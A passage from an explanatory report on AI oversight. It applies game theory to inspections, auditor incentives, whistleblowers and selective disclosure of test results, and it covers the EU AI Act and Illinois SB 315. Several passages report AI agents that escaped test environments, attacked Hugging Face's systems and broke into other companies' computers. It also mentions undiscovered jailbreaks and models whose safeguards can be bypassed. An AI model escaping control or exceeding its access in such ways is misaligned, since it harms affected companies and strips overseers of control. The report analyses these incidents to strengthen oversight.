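In the approval example, the same constraint can lead the regulator to approve developers that admit to being unsafe. Suppose the regulator approves every developer that claims to be safe, later learns the truth for free, and can take back half of a liar's gain. Lying is then worth 0.5 to an unsafe developer. To persuade unsafe developers to tell the truth, the regulator would have to approve half of those that admit to being unsafe, and its expected payoff would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. If it could take back only a quarter of the gain or less, refusing everyone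 would be at least as good. A regulator with weak penalties therefore has good reason to inspect before a release.

### How a regulator can bind itself

A legislature can commit a regulator to inspections by writing their frequency into law, as the US Mine Act of 1977 does by requiring at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine. Legislators and courts can then see whether the inspections took place. The law should fix the number of visits but not their dates, since a company that knows the date can prepare for the visit.

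A public random draw can fix the inspection rate without letting any company know in advance whether it will be inspected. Developers would first file their safety claims. The regulator would give each claim a number from 0 to 9 and publish the list of numbers without the claims' contents. It would then draw two different digits in public and inspect every claim assigned either one. Each claim would have a 20% chance of inspection, and anyone could tell whether the regulator had skipped a selected claim.

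There are only a few frontier developers, so the regulator should select individual claims at random to inspect, rather than whole companies. If it inspected each company with probability 20% a year, a company would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without an inspection. If it instead checked each claim with the same probability, a company that filed 50 claims a year, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards, could expect ten checks a year. The penalty for each false claim would still have to be large enough to outweigh what the company gained from it.

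The legislature can also set aside money that can be spent only on inspections, so that the regulator saves little by skipping them. If skipping an inspection saved the regulator only 0.01, fewer than 1% of unsafe developers would lie, even without a promise to inspect. But the better inspections deter lying, the fewer violations they find and the more wasteful they look, so a regulator that inspects honest companies and finds nothing wrong may need protection from budget cuts.

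### What the EU has done with its powers

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request evidence from AI developers or gather it itself. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documents from their providers, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, full powers start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

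*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission would evaluate a model. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure it runs on. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the provider turn off logging, so that the provider can't see what the evaluators did. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

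The regulation also gives providers some protection against wrongful findings. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, though the Commission may redact confidential material.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they also apply to companies that ignore a request for information, give a misleading answer or obstruct an evaluation. If access to the European market were worth a tenth of a company's annual turnover, the maximum fine would be 30% of the value of that access, or 0.3 in the units of the approval example. Even if a company caught lying also lost all of that access, the Commission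 would have to inspect about 77% of claims to deter lying.

The Commission can take away market access as well as money. On 11 September, its spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, so it may have earned months of revenue by the time of a recall. This is close to the situation Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk describe.

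The Commission has five years after a violation ends to fine a company, and each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. If a concealed violation has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, it has a 23% chance of being discovered within five years and a 40% chance within ten.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

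The documents were headed "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding. It also describes a type of simple request that a company may ignore, which applies to certain AI systems built on those models.

A company that receives a binding request still decides what goes into its answer. By November, all the companies had replied and the Commission was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed.

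The companies had already filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the reports didn't give the full picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. An inspector with access to a company's systems might find incidents the company has missed.

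The publicly known steps up to early December 2026 were all requests for information. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged EU leaders to follow these up with evaluations, market removals and fines, and to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is working on its own secure test environments so that it needn't rely on providers' statements alone. The Commission may face a legal obstacle, since Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

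Neither the implementing regulation nor the Commission's public statements specify how often the Commission will inspect. Under the regulation, it "may" request access and "may" open proceedings, but there is no set schedule, minimum number or method of selection. Virkkunen told reporters that the first step is always a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the part of the Act on evaluations, also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before asking for access. Both steps may avoid unnecessary inspections, but they also warn the company that one could follow.

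The Commission may not need a schedule to investigate developers that have had an incident. In the approval example without commitment, 5% of the developers that claim to be safe are lying. Suppose that in any year a liar has a 30% chance of a public incident and an honest developer has a 5% chance. After an incident, the probability that a developer is lying rises to 24%. The expected loss from not inspecting is then 0.48, well above the inspection cost of 0.1, so a regulator will inspect. After a year without an incident, the probability falls to 3.7% and the expected loss to about 0.075, which is less than the cost of inspecting, so a regulator won't inspect.

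A regulator that reacts only to incidents will miss companies that hide their problems well. The Commission could reduce this risk by announcing that it will evaluate a certain share of the most capable models each year, whether or not there has been an incident. It might have to justify each choice, since according to Mondaq, evaluations are for cases where the information already gathered is insufficient.

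Hungary has proposed placing external evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Evaluators already on site could check one more claim with less effort, so they would have less reason to skip the check.

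## Using auditors, rivals and whistleblowers as sources of evidence

Inspectors have to look for evidence that other people may already have. Employees know which tests a model failed, rivals can test a released model, and Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI realised it had lost control of its agents. None of these sources is neutral. A rival may exaggerate, an employee may be afraid to speak, and an auditor may want the developer to hire it again next year.

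### When the speakers want opposite things

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can prove what they say. They found that a regulator that is sceptical and knows what the parties want may not need competition, since unraveling can bring out the facts. If the regulator is credulous or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

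In the earlier release example, the level *t* that the safeguards justify is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A credulous regulator infers nothing from silence, so it allows a silent developer 0.5. The developer therefore proves *t* only when it is above 0.5, and the regulator's average squared error is 0.042. If a rival can also prove *t* and wants the release to be as narrow as possible, it proves every level below 0.5, so the regulator always learns the truth without having to interpret silence. A second developer that wanted looser treatment for everyone would hide the same facts as the first and add nothing.

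An opponent won't always have proof. Let the developer have proof of *t* with probability *q* and the opponent with probability *r*, independently of each other, and let the regulator be sceptical. The developer reveals good news and the opponent reveals bad news. If both are silent, the regulator allows a release of *v*, where

*v*/(1 − *v*) = √[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)].

With *q* at 75%, the results are:

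| Chance that the opponent has proof | Release allowed when both are silent | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| 96% | 0.71 | 0.007 |

In the bottom row, silence is now evidence of strong safeguards, because the opponent would probably have spoken if they were weak. A developer with strong safeguards that kept no records gets a release more than twice as wide as it would without an opponent, so honest developers have a reason to want well-informed critics.

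### A claim and a chance to refute it

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the decision maker knows that the speakers' interests conflict. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example based on theirs, in which a judge must decide how much damage a defendant did. The lawyers on both sides know the true amount, but only the defendant's lawyer has evidence. She can show only one piece, and each piece rules out just one wrong figure.

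Suppose the damage could be any whole number of millions from $0 to $100 million, and is really $30 million. The case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff's lawyer claims a figure.
2. The defendant's lawyer shows one piece of evidence and claims a figure of her own.
3. The judge accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the evidence rules it out, in which case he accepts the defendant's.

If the plaintiff's lawyer claims the true figure, $30 million, the defendant's lawyer can't refute him, since there is no evidence against the truth. If he claims $80 million, she proves that figure wrong and claims $0, and his client gets nothing. So he tells the truth. The judge learns the exact amount, although the defendant's evidence can exclude only one figure out of 101. The judge doesn't need to know the range of possible figures. If the judge heard only from the defendant's lawyer, she could claim $0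 whatever the damage was, and the judge would learn almost nothing.

A regulator could use the same procedure after an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. The victim would say how many machines the agent reached, and the regulator would accept that number unless the developer's logs disproved it.

The procedure can work even if some records are missing. If the defendant's lawyer can refute only 90% of false claims, a plaintiff who falsely claims $100 million expects to receive $10 million on average, and so gains by exaggerating only if the true damage is below $10 million. If the lawyer can refute only half, the plaintiff gains whenever the damage is below $50 million. A developer that keeps poor logs is therefore more exposed to exaggerated claims. The procedure also requires that the plaintiff knows the truth and that the two sides don't privately settle on a figure that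 suits them both.

### Which lies other people can expose

In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) sort lies by who could disprove them. In their example, a government is deciding whether to allow a construction project. The threat to the environment is medium, and both the building firm and an environmental group know this. The firm has found damage that rules out a low threat, while the group has no evidence. If the threat were high, both could prove it.

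The firm wants to claim that the threat is low, and only the firm holds the evidence that would disprove that claim when it is false. The group wants to claim that the threat is high, and nobody can disprove that. But if the threat were high, the group could prove it, so the government can ask for proof and infer that the threat is not high if the group provides none.

False statements about AI models fall into the same classes:

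| False statement | Who could disprove it | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer says its model passed every test, but an employee has a copy of a failed one | Someone else | Protect the employee |
| A developer says its monitors raised no alarms, and only its own servers hold the logs | Only the speaker | Demand the logs or inspect them |
| A rival says a model can escape its controls, but has never seen it do so | Nobody | Ask the rival for a demonstration |

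Banerjee and colleagues assume that every party knows the truth and can present all its evidence at once, and that the government can fine the parties. Fining them for contradicting each other would give them a reason to tell the truth, but they could also avoid the fine by agreeing on a lie. Banerjee and colleagues design payments that eliminate each class of lie in turn, so that every equilibrium produces the right decision and nobody pays. This is possible if and only if, whenever two situations call for different decisions, at least one party has different evidence in each. They call this condition *measurability*.

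A model with an undiscovered jailbreak fails the condition, because everyone has the same evidence they would have if the model had no jailbreak. Adding rivals and whistleblowers doesn't help until one of them finds the jailbreak.

Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing lies that otherwise only the developer could disprove. An Illinois law on frontier AI, SB 315, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The company must send monthly updates to an employee who makes a report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. Employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. The summaries should make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem.

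Anonymity matters more when many people know the same secret. Suppose exposing a violation is worth 1 to each employee who knows about it, and whoever reports it loses 0.2. If only one employee knows, that employee will report it. If ten know, each hopes another will report it, and in the equilibrium where all ten report with the same probability, there is a 17% chance that nobody does. If anonymity reduces the loss to 0.05, that chance falls to about 4%.

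*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers parties trying to influence a decision. It finds that when disclosing evidence is burdensome or risky, each party may disclose less if it expects others to disclose more, and adding a party can leave the decision maker worse off. When concealing or falsifying evidence is burdensome or risky instead, openness by one party can encourage openness by the others. A regulator that wants many sources should therefore reduce the burdens and risks of reporting and increase those of concealment.

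### Paying an auditor to report bad news

An auditor starts with no stake in the result, but a developer can give it one. Tirole modelled this problem in 1986, and *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) sets out a compact version of his model. In this model, a supervisor either finds hard evidence about a firm or finds nothing. It can hide evidence but can't forge it. The firm may secretly pay the supervisor to hide what it found, but the supervisor receives only a fraction *k* of each payment because disguising a bribe wastes money.

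In the approval example, a developer is safe with probability 0.6 and gains 1 from approval. Suppose an auditor finds proof of a violation at 80% of unsafe developers and never at a safe one. An unsafe developer caught by the auditor would pay up to 1 to suppress the report, and the auditor would receive up to *k*. The regulator must therefore pay the auditor at least *k* for a damaging report. If the auditor earned only a fixed salary, it would take the bribe, and the regulator would learn nothing from a clean report.

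Leaving the auditor's basic fee aside, the regulator can expect:

| Arrangement | Reward for a damaging report | Regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| No auditor | – | 0 |
| Auditor who would never take a bribe | 0 | 0.44 |
| Half of each bribe reaches the auditor | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| All of each bribe reaches the auditor | 1 | 0.12 |

The auditor is worth hiring in every case, but the reward needed to prevent bribery could be enormous. If approval were worth $1 billion to a developer and half of any bribe reached the auditor, the auditor would have to be paid $500 million for a damaging report.

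A cheaper solution is to penalise the auditor if its silence comes to light. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a later incident exposes the hidden finding, and the auditor would then lose a licence worth 1. An auditor that stays silent now loses 0.3 on average, so a reward of 0.2 is enough instead of the previous 0.5. This works only if the licence is worth a lot, and an auditor with one or two clients may have little to lose.

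A developer can also pay the auditor not to look. Suppose the auditor values the effort of a proper audit at 0.05. An unsafe developer has an 80% chance of being caught, so it would pay up to 0.8 to avoid the audit, of which 0.4 would reach the auditor. If the reward for finding evidence is 0.5, the auditor expects 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.35 from doing its job, which is less than the bribe. The reward has to rise to about 0.56 to prevent the deal. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) likewise find that the principal must widen the gap between what it pays for an empty report and what it pays for one with evidence to prevent such deals. These deals may also be harder to discover afterwards, because the auditor never has a finding to hide.

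Collusion doesn't always leave the regulator worse off. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that it does no harm in a model where the supervisor monitors how hard someone works and reports hard evidence. The effect of collusion also depends on whom the evidence favours. If a regulator approves a developer only when the auditor produces unforgeable proof of safety, an unsafe developer gains nothing by paying the auditor to stay silent. But often nobody can produce proof of safety.

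### When the auditor's report is soft

If an auditor can simply assert that it found a violation, a reward of 0.5 for each damaging report gives it a reason to accuse every developer. Baliga's solution is to ask the developer as well. Applied to the approval example, the rule would be:

- If both report a violation, the regulator refuses approval and pays the auditor 0.5.
- If both report none, it approves the developer and pays the auditor nothing.
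- If they disagree, it refuses approval and pays the auditor nothing.

This rule depends on the developer knowing what the auditor found. If the auditor invents a violation, the developer denies it and the auditor gains nothing. The developer has no reason to deny a real violation, since the regulator would refuse approval anyway. It would have to pay 1 to buy the auditor's agreement, as much as it would gain from approval. In Baliga's model, the rule costs the principal no more than one based on hard evidence.

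The rule has weaknesses in the approval example. The auditor loses nothing by accusing a safe developer, so it could threaten to do so unless the developer pays. Baliga's definition of collusion doesn't cover such threats because it includes only deals that leave both sides better off than honest reporting. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides always report no violation, because an auditor that reported a violation alone would earn nothing.

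*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) shows that an inspector's reports can be worthless without a cross-check. An engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty, while the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the worker can't secretly pay the engineer, a fixed salary keeps the engineer honest, because he gains nothing by lying. If the worker can, and the engineer can always understate the faults, his reports are worthless however much the employer pays him. He becomes useful again if the employer can later observe something that depends on quality and base his pay on it. An AI auditor's pay could depend on the number of serious incidents at the companies it passed.

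### Who hires the auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

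The law requires auditors to have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). But the developer hires the auditor, and even an auditor with no other tie to the developer wants to keep it as a client. The developer can therefore put pressure on the auditor legally, without paying a bribe. If an audit earns a profit of $2 million a year, and the auditor values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, losing the client costs it $18 million in future profits, at their present value.

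Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to examine. DLA Piper (2026) reads the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider audit that covers the whole Act and the company's internal controls. A company that had failed to report an incident could still pass the narrower audit. Both audits check compliance, so a company with a vague framework could pass either one even if its models were unsafe.

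The law also regulates auditors' access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft says that a redacted report must be published within 30 days and that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the results. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Publication may matter more than these fines, because a damaging audit could cost a large developer far more in lost customers.

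Other proposals would have the government license private auditors, often called independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI has republished, describes several:

| Proposal or law | What the private verifier does | What happens as a result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026 | Audits how the largest developers manage risk | The verifier reports to federal overseers |
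| California's SB 813, as drafted | Sets standards, with accreditation from the attorney general | Developers that meet them get a shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | Certifies companies; the state may approve up to five verifiers | Certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it |

Supporters say that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition would keep their standards up to date. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball have developed versions of the idea, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's into model legislation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public can't currently tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, because the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing.

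The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes. A verifier known to be strict could lose business to a lenient one, so competition might lower standards. If a developer could approach all five of Connecticut's verifiers and mention only the one that passed it, and each had a 10% chance of passing it by mistake, the developer would have a 41% chance of getting at least one mistaken pass.

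Letting the government set the standard removes part of the problem. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the Obernolte–Trahan bill in Congress would make verification mandatory for the most powerful models. CAISI, with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, would decide what level of risk is acceptable. But a verifier could still be lenient in judging whether a developer has met that standard.

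Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also favours mandatory verification for catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, and voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property. It acknowledges that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. A developer that seeks certification to reassure its customers has some reason to choose a strict verifier, because its customers must trust the verifier, but one required by law to be certified may just want the easiest certificate.

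AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of insured damage in a year. An insurer that carelessly put the chance at 0.1% would charge about $1 million for cover that costs it $10 million on average. The insurer would lose its own money by being lenient, while a verifier paid only in fees would not. But insurers have little reason to worry about losses larger than they could pay. If an insurer has $5 billion of capital, a $500 billion catastrophe costs it no more than a $5 billion one.

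As a simpler change, developers could keep paying for audits while the regulator assigns auditors by lot from a licensed list. Auditors would then gain no extra business by being lenient. Random assignment wouldn't stop secret bribes, so auditors would still need a reward for damaging findings or a licence they feared losing.

### What outsiders get to see and publish

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why investigators need access as well as independence. Hugging Face could see what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI held the transcripts of what they had done inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research got a fuller set of transcripts only after pointing out gaps, so their visits produced evidence about OpenAI's disclosures as well as its agents.

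Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices might notice such gaps sooner, because they would know what records the company normally keeps. But Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier. He says this helps explain why organisations use consulting firms and why governments rely on independent civil servants who move between posts. Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken these ties, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems. Rotation would also add to companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival.

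An evaluator's independence is less useful to the public if the developer can veto what the evaluator publishes. As with the developer's own evidence, staying silent protects the developer mainly when outsiders don't know whether a finished report exists.

An audit report is less likely to be published when two companies can each veto it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two members of a team must both agree before either one's result is published. Suppose an audit covers a developer and the cloud company that runs its models, and each company's safeguards are equally likely to deserve any score from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each company vetoes the report if its own score is below 0.38, so the public sees only 38% of reports. A company with an excellent score may be unable to show it because its partner did badly. Publishing each company's results separately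 would solve this problem, since neither could block the other's.

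## Anticipating how the developer will shape the evidence

The developer can shape the evidence before there is a test result to disclose, audit or suppress, because it often decides whether to run a test, how many times, on which version of the model, and when to stop. Even if every result is genuine, the results can mislead a regulator that doesn't know how the developer made those choices.

### The best of ten tests

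In the approval example, a developer is safe with probability 0.6, and the regulator approves only if it puts that probability at 2/3 or more. Suppose a safe developer passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If the two sides agree on a single test, the developer is safe and passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and is unsafe and passes with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A pass therefore raises the regulator's probability that the developer is safe to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, and it approves.

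Now suppose the developer privately runs the test ten times and shows only its best result. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe one fails all ten tests with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so 89% of unsafe developers also have a pass to show. On seeing a pass, the regulator should believe that the developer is safe with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.893) = 0.63.

This is too low for approval.

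| Tests run in private | Unsafe developers with a pass to show | Regulator's belief after seeing a pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.87 | Approve |
| 3 | 49% | 0.75 | Approve |
| 6 | 74% | 0.67 | Approve, barely |
| 10 | 89% | 0.63 | Refuse |

If the regulator assumes that a developer ran the test ten times, it also refuses one that ran it only once. Before it knows its type, a developer has a 62% chance of approval with one agreed test and no chance with ten hidden ones, so it would like to prove how many tests it ran. But that means proving that no other tests took place, which is hard.

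The regulator could demand more passes, such as six. If it knew that the developer had run exactly ten tests and at least six had passed, it could be almost certain that the developer was safe, because 99.8% of safe developers would pass that many and only 0.6% of unsafe ones would. But if the developer had picked its six passes from fifty runs, the regulator's belief that it is safe should be only 0.61. Even genuine results can be very weak evidence unless the regulator can also verify how many tests the developer ran.

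These figures assume that every run is independent. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so trying many of them helps a developer less than independent runs would. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that picking the best of 27 related versions requires the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the versions are.

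### Selective reporting of AI tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It covers two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

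To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any provider can submit as many private versions as the site has capacity for, and that the scores of identical copies differ by no more than statistical noise. But a company that picks its best score benefits from that noise. If the margin of error is about 20 points either way at 95% confidence, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limits the leaderboard to generally available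 models. This stops a company from listing a version that nobody else can use, but it doesn't by itself show how many versions the company tried.

When the number of attempts behind a published score is secret, Yang and Chen suggest calculating how many hidden attempts it would take for the claim to lose statistical support. They applied this to 394 claims on another leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even if nobody had tried hidden versions. One of the other three would lose its support if the company had tried three or more hidden versions.

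A company can also use different versions of a model for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way.

These examples concern capability tests, where companies want high scores. On tests for dangerous abilities they may want low scores, but there is less direct evidence of selective reporting on those tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, identifies one form of selective reporting, in which a company publishes results only for models with their safeguards switched on. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

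Developers can also choose a scoring method, without running extra tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-5.2 scored highest when the questions were multiple-choice, and Opus 4.6 scored highest when the same questions were open-ended.

Outsiders can rarely check such choices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

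People who see selected evidence allow for the selection, but not enough. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender had between 1 and 50 pieces of evidence and could show a receiver at most 1 or 3 of them. Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more to choose from, but they were still too optimistic. Selecting evidence and concealing it led to errors of about the same size, but selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. The receivers had an advantage over most regulators because they knew how much evidence the sender had.

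### One public test and further private ones

A developer might try to win trust by announcing a test in advance and letting the regulator see the result, whatever it is. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study what this achieves if the developer can then run more tests in private and publish only the results it likes. At first, neither side knows whether the model is safe. The developer can design any test it wants, and the regulator doesn't know how many extra tests the developer can run. Dai and colleagues compare the developer's payoff in this setting with its *commitment payoff*, what it could expect if it could promise to run no further tests.

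In their main example, the regulator chooses among three decisions, which could be refusal, a limited release and a full release. These are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The regulator refuses if the probability that the model is safe is below 1/3, and allows a full release if it is above 2/3. Suppose this probability starts at 0.2.

1. The public test that suits the developer best passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3, which is just enough for a limited release. The developer expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, its commitment payoff.
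2. Now suppose there is an even chance that the developer can run one more test in private. After a pass, it runs a test that reveals the truth. If the model is safe, it publishes the result and gets a full release. If not, it says nothing.
3. A regulator that sees only the public pass now knows that half of the safe developers would have shown it more. Its belief falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2, and it refuses.

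The developer therefore can't reach 1.2. The most it can expect in equilibrium is 1.05, according to a formula that Dai and colleagues derive. If the public test revealed everything, the developer would expect 0.6.

Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if the developer couldn't get a better decision by proving any of the facts that the belief leaves possible. A belief of 1/3 isn't credible here, because a developer with a safe model can prove it's safe and get a full release instead of a limited one. Dai and colleagues also give a result for cases where the developer always wants a higher decision and safer models deserve one. They show that the developer can then reach its commitment payoff, whatever the regulator believes about extra tests, if and only if its best public test produces only credible beliefs.

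An approve-or-refuse decision meets this condition. In the approval example, the developer's best public test passes every safe model and three quarters of the unsafe ones. A further test could not help the developer after either result, because a pass already secures approval, the best outcome available, and a failure proves that the model is unsafe.

When the best test produces a belief that isn't credible, the outcome depends on what the regulator knows about the developer's capacity for extra tests:

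- If the regulator knows the exact number, the developer always gets its commitment payoff. It can run that many meaningless tests and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing.
- If the regulator is nearly certain of the number, there is an equilibrium in which the developer gets close to its commitment payoff.
- If the regulator thinks that many different numbers are reasonably likely, the developer can fall short in every equilibrium.

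In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, first circulated in 2025, Arieli and Stewart (2026) remove the public test, so the developer runs all its tests in private and chooses what to disclose. They find that the developer can still reach its commitment payoff in some equilibrium if it can always run at least one test and the regulator can respond to unexpected evidence in a way that is bad enough for the developer. If what the developer wants doesn't depend on the facts, it can do this by repeating one strict test as often as possible and showing its best result.

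In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. Suppose the seller has an even chance, after each test, of being able to run another. The seller chooses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time. If the seller could run the test only once, a pass would raise the probability to 5/6. But with repetition, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so a pass raises the probability to exactly 3/4, and the buyer adopts.

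Arieli and Stewart reach a more optimistic conclusion than Dai and colleagues because their main result lets the receiver draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure. A regulator could decide that a model was unsafe even after seeing proof that it was safe. If beliefs must respect the evidence and what the developer wants doesn't depend on the facts, Arieli and Stewart need the same credibility condition as Dai and colleagues.

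A developer can do well in these models without helping the regulator. The buyer who adopts at exactly 3/4 gains nothing on average compared with refusing everything. In the three-decision example, the regulator would prefer the public test that gives the developer only 0.6, because it reveals whether the AI model is safe.

### When optional disclosure rewards gambling

The developer's control over disclosure can also affect what it builds. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) gives an example with two projects, which could be two ways of making a model safe. One is worth 4 for certain. The other is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The developer chooses a project in secret, and then has proof of the project's value with probability *q*. It can show the proof or hide it, and the developer's payoff is what the regulator believes the project is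 worth.

The developer would do best if everyone knew it had chosen the sure project, but this isn't an equilibrium. If the regulator expected that choice, it would value a silent developer's project at 4. A developer that secretly gambled could then show a 6 and hide a 0. It would expect (6 + 4)/2 = 5 with proof and 4 without, so gambling would be worth 4 + *q*.

When *q* is at most 1/2, the developer gambles in the only equilibrium. The regulator expects this, so the developer gets 3 on average, three quarters of what the sure project would have brought. When *q* is higher, the regulator thinks worse of silence, and the gamble is less attractive.

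Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the developer's payoff can fall close to half of the maximum, but never below half. For example, suppose the gamble is instead a 1% chance of 205, worth 2.05 on average, and proof is available only 1% of the time. A regulator that expects this gamble values a silent developer's project at about 2.03. When proof is available, a developer that chose the sure project gets 4, while one that gambled expects 2.05 + 0.99 × 2.03, or about 4.06. The developer therefore gambles and gets about 51% of the maximum on average.

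If a rival can also disclose bad results, the developer gains less from taking risks. It still takes too much risk if it is more likely than the rival to have proof, and too little if the rival is more likely to have it. It chooses the best project when both are equally likely to have proof.

### Choosing not to look

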